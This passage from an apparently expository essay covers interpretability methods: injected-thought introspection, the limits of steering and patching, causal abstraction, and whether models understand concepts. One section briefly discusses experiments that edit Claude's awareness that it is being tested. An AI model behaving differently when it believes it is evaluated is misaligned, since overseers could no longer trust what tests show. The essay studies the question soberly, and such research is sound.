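The separate mechanisms for detection and naming suggest a fairly simple account of these results. An injected vector could trigger a general anomaly signal because it doesn't fit the context. The same vector would make its own word more likely, so a model that had to name the thought would tend to say "bread", for example, without needing to recognise that it was thinking about bread. Lindsey's results with random vectors fit this account, because Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought but named words with no clear pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

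Some of his other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, he added a concept vector to the activations at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did substantially better than chance, so they could keep the concept separate from the text. A general alarm wouldn't explain this, although the two prompts might lead the model to read different parts of the same activations.

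In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the answer an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when he added the "bread" vector to activations before the inserted answer. If the vector had only signalled that something was abnormal, the model should have been more likely to call the word an accident. The model was apparently checking whether its earlier activations fitted the word.

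That check could still be quite narrow. The model might compare a word with what it had predicted, without representing that it had an intention. Lindsey found that the layer that most affected this behaviour was earlier than the one that most affected the detection of injected thoughts, so the two probably use different mechanisms. He doesn't claim that either is human-like self-awareness, and he didn't directly identify a representation of the model's own thoughts.

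## What can a steering experiment not show?

If adding an "honesty" vector makes a language model more honest, the vector is sufficient to change the model's answers at the layer and strength tested. The result doesn't show that the model relies on the vector when nobody adds it, or that no other vector would work. The vector may even represent something that often accompanies honesty, such as caution, rather than honesty itself. Researchers need separate controls for each of these claims.

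### Many vectors, one effect

A network with only three hidden numbers shows how little we can infer from the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one that copies its input. Given a number $x$, it computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and takes the dot product with $(0, 2, 1)$:

$$y = 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The first entry of the activation has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, so the network passes its input on through the third entry.

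Suppose we want to steer the network to output 5 when its input is 1. The activation is (1, 0, 1), and adding (0, 0, 4) works. Adding (0, 2, 0) also works, even though the activation's second entry is 0 for every input the network could receive. Adding (7, 1, 2), which changes all three entries, works too. Infinitely many vectors have this effect, and we can't tell from the output which of them resembles the network's own computation.

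Ablation is more informative here. Setting the second entry to 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0, while setting the third to 0 breaks the network. In a language model, ablation can still miss a representation that the model normally uses if another part of the model compensates for its removal.

### A push towards particular words

A concept vector often makes the concept's own name more likely. In a long answer, writing that word once can change the rest of the answer. Neel Nanda raises this problem in his commentary, invited by Anthropic, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In the experiments he discusses, researchers edited Claude's apparent awareness that it was being tested and then let it write an answer. The edit might only make Claude less likely to write a word such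 as "test". Claude would then behave differently because its own text no longer mentioned a test, regardless of what it represented internally. Nanda expects some real effect as well, but he considers these experiments less reliable than others in the paper he is commenting on.

He also suggests a possible control, in which researchers remove the relevant words from the model's vocabulary and leave its activations alone. He thinks this might also change the results substantially. If the effect were as large as the one from steering, the steering result would be no evidence of an internal judgement. Researchers can also steer the model while forbidding those words, or make it answer with a letter unrelated to the concept.

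Some results are hard to explain as an edit just making one word more likely. In one experiment that Nanda finds convincing, an edit changed the end of a line of poetry from "the coming fight" to "the morning light". Making "light" more likely would explain the last word but not "morning", which Claude wrote before it. The edit apparently changed a plan for the end of the line, and Claude then wrote "morning" to lead up to it.

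### Concepts that overlap

A vector can also change an answer because it overlaps with the vector for the answer. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could first work out "France" and then look up its capital. Suppose researchers replace France with Italy in the activations and the model answers "Rome". This could happen even if the model never uses "France" as an intermediate step. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus one for "capital city", the edit also turns most of "Paris" into "Rome", so it could change an answer that the model found from a general association between champagne and French things.

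To test whether overlap explains the result, researchers can swap the answers directly, replacing Paris with Rome at the same layers. If it does, this swap should work about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. In the experiments on Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better in the middle layers, which is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate step.

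The same control gave a different result when Nanda and two collaborators repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the country seemed to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. Without the control, the researchers could have counted the weak effect as a successful replication.

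### Too strong, or simply damaging

Many steering experiments work only at strengths that ordinary text never produces. Lindsey and colleagues had to set Claude's synonym features to about four times their natural activity before the answers changed, and Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors worked best at ten times their normal strength. Later layers may respond to such activations in ways they never otherwise do. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Grant and colleagues showed that edits can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways.

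High strengths also magnify errors in the vector. Suppose an honesty vector contains 0.1 units of formality for every unit of honesty. This hardly matters at a strength of 1, but at a strength of 20 it adds 2 units of formality, which could be as much as a legal contract produces. Researchers can limit this problem by recording how far activations extend along the vector in ordinary text and keeping the edited activations within that range.

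If a model fails at a task after a concept is removed, that doesn't by itself show that it was using the concept, because a damaged model fails at many things. Nanda and his collaborators found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean?" were often active in Qwen's J-space when a sentence was ambiguous. They subtracted the vectors for these tokens and gave Qwen the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat", but in one steered answer it praised the nutritional benefits of eggs instead.

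This could mean that Qwen uses these vectors to work out what a sentence means, or that the edit impaired the model more generally. The researchers counted only coherent, on-topic answers, which excludes obvious damage but not subtle damage. They treat the results as preliminary, and Nanda says it is always hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model. If the steered model did as well as the unsteered one on similarly difficult tasks that contain no ambiguity, general damage would be a much less likely explanation.

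### Random vectors and harder comparisons

To check that an effect depends on a vector's direction, researchers often add random vectors of the same length for comparison. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments, for example, a random vector had no effect on which tasks Gemma chose. This test is a useful minimum, but most vectors should pass it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to almost any direction the model uses, so it should have little effect.

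Comparing a concept's vector with vectors for other concepts is a harder test than comparing it with random vectors. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on a 13-billion-parameter model, a vector derived from likely and unlikely text was nearly as good as the truth vector at making the model label false statements as true. Compared only with random vectors, the truth vector would probably have looked highly specific to truth.

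Researchers can also shuffle the labels before computing the vector. The resulting vector comes from the same texts as the real one but has no consistent relation to the concept. If steering with it also produces the effect, the effect comes from the texts or the procedure.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction can mislead, though it can seem safer than adding a vector because the amount comes from a real run of the model. In their example, a network's three-number activation is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose we copy the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the second run into the first. The component grows from 0.71 to 3.54, which adds 2 to each of the first two entries. The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

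The patch makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5, but it doesn't change the third entry, which normally passes the input on. Instead, it takes the difference between the inputs from the first entry, which can't affect the output, and uses it to change the second entry, which can affect the output but is 0 for every input unless patched. Patching either of these entries alone would do nothing. Makelov and colleagues say that such a patch activates a "dormant" pathway. This makes it look as if the network uses this direction, which they call an interpretability illusion.

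Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect which name appears twice and pass its position to later heads. The multilayer perceptron in layer 8 appeared to contribute very little. They searched in that perceptron for a direction that represents the repeated name's position, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They then patched the direction between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, to make GPT-2 choose the wrong name.

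In the table, a reduction of 0% means that GPT-2's preference for the right name didn't change, and 100% means that on average it no longer preferred either name.

| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The perceptron's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
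| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its largely disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "disconnected" part of a direction has no effect on later computation. A perceptron in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden numbers but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. Removing the disconnected part should not weaken the effect of a direction that the model uses. After this removal, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, but the one in the perceptron lost most of it.

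### Was it really an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of distributed alignment search, disputes this view. It argues that these effects are facts about how networks represent information and that researchers should want to discover them. It also interprets the change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets more than 90% of these sentences right.

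Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that the share of changed answers is too crude a measure. GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. By our calculation, a reduction of 46.7% would lower this to roughly 6 to 1, so few answers would change. Three components with the same effect, however, would together reverse the preference. This is a good reason to take the 46.7% seriously as an effect of the patch, but it doesn't show whether the perceptron contributes to GPT-2's ordinary answers.

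Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, the third entry of the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues used this shorter vector to patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was only 1.8. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5, so the faithful direction passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because only one direction affects this network's output, and removing the disconnected part from either vector leaves that direction. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the test works.

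Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it could succeed just by making the model return the other fact's answer. It would probably fail on any other pair. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

As the first row of the table shows, replacing the perceptron's whole activation didn't move GPT-2 towards the other name at all. Whether or not we call the perceptron result an illusion, this layer doesn't seem to pass on the name's position in ordinary operation, though researchers can make it do so with the learned direction.

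### When a part does more than the whole

Patching even the faithful direction in GPT-2 gave a puzzling result. It reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, while patching the entire residual stream, which contains that direction, reduced it by only 123.6%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. If researchers split an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching the whole activation from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. By our calculation, patching along roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) raises it by 8.3, to 9.3, a value the network would never output for either input. Patching the remaining directions together would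 lower the output by 4.3.

Distributed alignment search tends to find directions that change a model's answer more than changing the input does, because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B pairs of movie reviews with opposite opinions. Patching one learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the review, instead of maximising the direction's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. They found this in fourteen models, so the excess comes largely from the training objective.

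On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their edits change the output, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence that a method has isolated a concept, and that researchers should compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. This comparison also applies to steering, where researchers can choose any strength and easily produce larger effects than the model's own activations would.

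Patching the whole activation at a single token can also understate what the model represents. When the two reviews differed in an adjective and a verb, patching either word in an early layer changed the answer only about half as much as patching the entire layer, because the activation at the other word still came from the original review.

### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Researchers often want to show that a model follows a particular algorithm, not just that it uses one concept. In an approach called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm and look for a mapping between its variables and the model's activations. If editing the activations always changes the model's output the same way that editing the corresponding variables would change the algorithm's output, they conclude that the model implements the algorithm.

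In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that almost any network can be mapped to almost any algorithm for the same task if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are; that no layer loses information about the input; and that every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task.

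This is because the mapping could act as an enormous lookup table. Every activation still identifies the complete input, so the table can list the value of each of the algorithm's variables for that input. When researchers change a variable, the table can supply an activation that produces the output the algorithm would give. The mapping then carries out the algorithm itself, so the test succeeds regardless of what the network computes.

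Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a sufficiently flexible mapping, the edits gave the predicted answer 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. With a linear mapping, the edits came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

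The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a mapping from limited data, or that a learned mapping will work on new inputs. These mappings did work on held-out sentences, but in another task, one of the proposed algorithms never got above about 50% with any mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their mappings. So researchers can't yet match every network to every algorithm in practice.

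A search for a mapping between a model's activations and a set of variables can succeed even when the model hasn't learned those variables, if the mapping is flexible enough. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem with probes, where a powerful classifier can learn a task by itself. Allowing only linear mappings helps, but only if the model represents its variables linearly, and some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction. A useful control is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there, success on the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned.

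This objection applies much less to ordinary steering, because adding a difference-of-means vector is a very simple edit and nobody trains the vector to produce the desired output. Still, if one proposed algorithm passes the test, others may pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the number of possible algorithms vast, and adds that researchers usually test a random sample of inputs because testing every input is impractical.

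### What unreliable steering tells us

A steering vector can have a clear average effect and still fail on many inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varied greatly between inputs and was reversed for some of them. Papers that report an average effect should therefore also report the share of inputs for which steering improved the result and the share for which it made the result worse.

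*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that asking the model for a concept in the prompt worked better than steering. This result is useful for choosing how to control a model, but it provides little evidence about whether the model represents the concept. Prompting and steering could both activate the same representation, with the prompt activating it at more suitable places and strengths.

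Failure to steer is also easy to misinterpret. Davarmanesh and colleagues made many seemingly unsteerable concepts in Llama 3.1 8B steerable by changing only which of four tokens they took their vectors from. Four other methods of learning vectors improved similarly, so the problem wasn't specific to the recursive feature machine.

A failed steering experiment shows only that one vector didn't work at the location and strengths tested. The failure is more informative if the same procedure works on similar concepts, or if patching in a real activation that contains the concept also has no effect.

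Trying more settings can create false successes as well. With four possible tokens at each of Llama's 32 layers, there are 4³² combinations, or about 18 quintillion. Even a modest search could find a setting that works on a few test prompts by chance. Researchers should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report the results on another.

### An invented honesty experiment

Suppose a language model is playing a used-car salesperson. The prompt includes each car's records, and 200 customers ask about a car's faults, for example whether it has been in an accident. The model answers honestly 40% of the time. Researchers compute an honesty vector from unrelated prompts that tell the model either to be honest or to lie. When they add this vector at layer 20, the share of honest answers rises to 75%.

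The table gives one possible result for each control, with all numbers invented, and the conclusion it would permit.

| Control | Possible result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Add random and shuffled-label vectors of the same length | 41% honest | The effect depends on the vector's direction |
| Add a "caution" vector of the same length | 65% honest | Much of the effect could come from caution |
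| Ask about the car's strengths, such as a new engine | The steered model denies half of them | The vector makes the model negative about the car, even when that is dishonest |
| Forbid words such as "honestly" and require the answer A or B | 73% honest | A push towards those words explains little of the effect |
| Keep activations within their range on ordinary text | 58% honest | About half of the improvement requires unnaturally large activations |
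| Patch in the whole layer from a run with an instruction to be honest | 60% honest | The vector goes 15 points beyond what the model's own activations do |
| Ablate the direction in conversations where the model is normally honest | Honesty falls from 95% to 94% | There is little sign that the model needs this direction |
| Compare each answer with and without steering, on new questions | 50% become more honest, 15% less | The average hides questions on which the vector backfires |

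These results show that the vector makes the model more likely to admit a car's faults, but they don't show that the vector is the model's representation of honesty, because caution had a similar effect and the steered model denied some of the car's real strengths.

Different results would support a stronger claim. Suppose the caution vector had no effect, the steered model still confirmed the car's strengths, and ablation lowered honesty from 95% to 60% without affecting the model's other abilities. We could then conclude that the model uses this direction to answer honestly in sales conversations. The researchers would have to repeat the ablation in medical conversations to find out whether the model uses the same direction when a patient asks about a diagnosis.

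## Do these representations amount to understanding?

Even if we knew from probing and steering experiments that a model used the same representation of honesty with car buyers and with patients, we wouldn't know whether the model understands honesty. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond a useful internal state, and some would deny that a system trained only on text could understand a concept.

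Whether a model understands is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for what it feels like to be in a mental state, and "access consciousness" for the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. A model might understand the word "pain" without feeling anything. Access consciousness is closer to understanding, because we expect someone who understands a concept to be able to reason with it. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long make this distinction in a commentary on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which found that Claude can report and reason with the concepts in its J-space. They take this as evidence of access consciousness but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness.

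### When does an activation represent something?

On one long-standing view, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this view makes probes relevant to philosophy. If a probe can read a country from a model's activations, the activations carry information about that country. By this standard, a model represents every concept that researchers can decode from it, even phrase boundaries, which BERT hardly seemed to rely on.

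Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

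The third criterion exists because representations should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some part of BERT represents parts of speech and can represent the wrong one. Smoke can't misrepresent fire in this way. If a smoke machine fills a room, we may wrongly conclude that there is a fire, but the error is in our conclusion and not in the smoke.

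Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for different theories, not as a complete definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the criteria define representation relative to a task, which makes it harder to explain a model's behaviour across tasks. It also drops misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

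The objection about tasks matters for shared concepts because a model could meet all three criteria on every task while using a different pattern of activations for each one. The criteria cover whether a concept is decodable and causally used, but not whether its representation is invariant across tasks.

### Does a model represent France?

If a model is asked about the country that makes champagne, in questions that never name France, it meets the information criterion only if its activations distinguish these questions from questions about other countries. Researchers could test this by training a probe on prompts that name the country, then applying it to these questions.

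There is good evidence that Claude meets the use criterion. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Butlin and colleagues report that replacing one J-space concept with another changed the answers to many different questions in the expected way. If the replacement merely made a word such as "Italy" more likely, it wouldn't produce Italy's capital and currency.

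Misrepresentation is the hardest criterion to test. Suppose a model is asked what kind of head of state the country with the Monte Carlo casino has. Its France representation becomes active, and it wrongly answers "president". If replacing France with Monaco in the activations corrects the answer to "prince", the model seems to have made the mistake because it represented Monte Carlo as being in France. But the representation might stand for "France and the small French-speaking places next to it". In that case, it was correct about Monte Carlo, and the mistake happened in a later step.

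*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one way to decide what a representation stands for. On some theories, an internal state represents what it has the function of representing, and it gets that function from a history of selection, as hearts got the function of pumping blood. Training is also a kind of selection. If the France representation persisted because it helped the model predict text about France, activating it for Monaco is an error. Researchers can't easily reconstruct the history of selection in training, but they could check whether the representation is active for Monaco usually or only occasionally.

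### From concepts to beliefs

A model might believe a statement such as "Paris is in France", which is true, but it can't believe "France" alone, which is neither true nor false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling an internal representation of truth belief-like in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees.

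| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | It marks "Paris is not in France" as false |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it the same way across subjects | The direction for facts about cities also works for the sizes of numbers |
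| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Changing it affects answers that depend on where Paris is |

To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, then pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was apparently using that belief. This test is harder than Marks and Tegmark's, in which a truth vector changed whether LLaMA-2 labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE, because it also requires the belief to affect a decision that depends on it.

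Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model with a different truth direction for every subject might still represent which statements are true, but researchers couldn't read its beliefs on subjects they hadn't tested. Current truth probes only partly meet the standards, since even good ones lose accuracy on more complicated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets all four standards. They think it would then be much less helpful to say that models have beliefs.

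### Can text alone give words meaning?

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known example, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. It can make small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across bears or sticks.

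Today's language models can give fluent advice about bears because their training text contains much more about bears than the islanders' small talk did. The octopus example is therefore a poor guide to what a system can learn to do from text. The claim about meaning could still be true, since an octopus with more text to learn from might give good advice without knowing what a bear is.

Other sceptics argue that language models can't know anything because they only predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans also came to track the truth about many things. Similarly, representing the world could help a model predict text.

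Some philosophers think that meaning comes from the connections between concepts. On these inferential role theories, you understand "France" if you can draw the right conclusions from it, for example that someone in Lyon is in Europe. Piantadosi and Hill argued on similar grounds in 2022 that language models don't need grounding in objects. Inferential role theories work especially well for words such as "and" and "justice", which don't refer to anything we can point to. Experiments on shared concepts are directly relevant to these theories because a France representation that many computations use could support the right inferences, whereas a separate representation for each question might leave those inferences unconnected.

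However, inferences alone may not determine what words are about. A long fantasy novel can support many conclusions about imaginary countries, and a system trained only on text might have no way to distinguish those countries from real ones.

Similarities in structure between a model's representations and the world could help answer whether those representations amount to understanding. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board. Probes could still read the state of each square from its activations. Huh and colleagues also found that the similarities between language models' representations of colour words roughly match how similar the colours look to people.

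The same pattern of similarities can still fit the world in more than one way. If the hues formed a perfectly even circle, you could rotate it so that "red" stood for green without changing any of the similarities. Real colours are less regular, which rules out many such mismatches. Jha and colleagues used irregular structure of this kind to translate between two embedding models without any matched examples. But they had vectors from both models, whereas the octopus has only the messages and nothing to match them with.

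Externalist theories offer another way to connect words to the world. Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because their community uses the word that way. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Mandelkern and Linzen, who used externalist arguments in 2023 to claim that language models can refer too. If this is right, researchers can't tell from activations alone whether a model's "France" refers to France, because that also depends on the word's history.

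Finally, many current models learn from more than text. As Beckmann and Queloz note, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to images of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply directly to such a model, although images don't necessarily show what a speaker intends.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz don't think that we have to choose between full understanding and none. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels:

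- **Conceptual understanding:** the model connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal feature.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding:** the model uses a compact rule that unifies many facts instead of memorising them separately.

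Grokking is one piece of evidence for the third level. A network first memorises its training examples and seems to make no further progress for a long time, then suddenly starts to solve new examples. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised examples with something simpler, much as a general rule for opposites could replace a table of antonym pairs.

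A model can use a general rule for some answers and memorised text or crude shortcuts for others. We need to look inside the model to tell which mechanism produced a particular answer. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass any conversation test the table covers, yet most people would say it understands nothing.

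Beckmann and Queloz's account is more convincing than some of the evidence they use for it. To show that Claude exploits its Golden Gate Bridge feature, they cite the experiment in which researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. Like other steering results, this one doesn't show that Claude needs the feature to answer ordinary questions about San Francisco.

Butlin and colleagues see the experiments on Claude's J-space as strong evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view that language models only repeat learned associations. When Claude calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared one after another in its J-space. A model that had only associated each sum with its answer wouldn't need these intermediate results.

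But Bender and her co-authors, whose 2021 paper made the phrase famous, also meant that language models combine words without any reference to meaning. The intermediate results don't refute this claim, because a pocket calculator has them too, and few people think it understands numbers. Butlin and colleagues are also unsure whether the concepts that Claude can report and reason with form a single stream. Different concepts might instead become available through separate mechanisms, perhaps some for arithmetic and others for creative writing.

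### Correct definitions, wrong answers

A model that uses one concept of rhyme for many purposes should be able to apply the rhyme schemes it can define. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to write in one, though it seemed to recognise afterwards that they didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

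Their argument is about exams. A few questions can show that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining, writing and recognising them. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if a person accepts an example $x$ as a valid use of the concept and 0 otherwise, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every way that humans interpret the concept,

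$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong. Exams designed for people are poor tests of such a model.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that 1 would mean guessing.

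The argument depends on how people would do on the same questions, and Mancoridis and colleagues compared models with people only informally. They give examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make, but many people can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it) and still miss it in a real argument. Some of the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and careful readers could disagree about those.

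Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. The researchers conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same concept. That could explain GPT-4o's errors, but it is less likely to explain why DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 may have misunderstood some concepts consistently, or the editing task may have been hard.

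The researchers also did not examine any activations. If they had, Opiełka and colleagues' experiments suggest they might have found that a model uses different mechanisms to define a concept and to apply it, as Llama used different function vectors for open and multiple-choice questions. Or the model could have the right representation both times and fail at a later step.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

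*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested the same idea on newer models, using visual puzzles instead of concepts such as rhyme. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* added five tests of the same rule, in which the model had to write a program for it, judge whether other pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The table gives the results on 400 puzzles.

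| Model | Solved the original puzzle | Passed all five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84–89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84–89% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |

Some of this gap arises because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. To check whether the variety of tests mattered, Beger and colleagues chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. When they gave it each of the five tests once, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When they gave it a single test five times, it failed at least once in 20.2%. Most of these failures therefore seem to be ordinary unreliability rather than a gap between different uses of the rule. Without the task of inventing pairs, the two figures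 were almost the same (15.0% and 14.4%).

The researchers also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. This low rate is not very surprising, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. But these cases show that a model can write down the right rule and then break it in a separate conversation. In some of the cases where the two agreed, the model may have consistently followed a different rule that also fitted the examples.

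On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve, but didn't measure how well people do on the five extra tests. Many people who could solve a puzzle couldn't write a program for it, so these scores don't show that the models understand the rules less well than people do. The models also ran at low reasoning effort and might have done better with more.

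### Fractured representations and human categories

Even a model that gives perfect answers could have poorly organised representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people developed images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and the researchers trained others by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder skull network could open or close the mouth, while such changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture. The researchers call representations like the trained network's fractured, because they split up things that belong together, and entangled, because they mix things that should be separate.

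They suspect that large models have the same problem, but a network that draws only one skull gains little from representing the mouth separately. A language model uses "France" in a huge number of contexts, so it gains more from a shared representation. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS, which moved adjectives and swapped numbers as intended, would probably have failed if the model's representations were badly fractured. However, the separate function vectors for different question formats suggest some fracturing.

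Models may also organise concepts differently from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with classic psychological studies of more than 1,000 items. The models' broad categories, such as birds and furniture, were similar to people's. But their representations reflected much less of how typical people consider each item to be. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers conclude that models compress concepts more than people do and lose some finer distinctions.

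They measured typicality by how similar an item's vector was to the vector for its category. As with function vectors, cosine similarity may be a poor guide to what a model can do with a concept. Even if models do organise birds differently from most people, this wouldn't show that they have no concept of a bird, since an ornithologist's categories also differ from most people's.

### What could more data settle?

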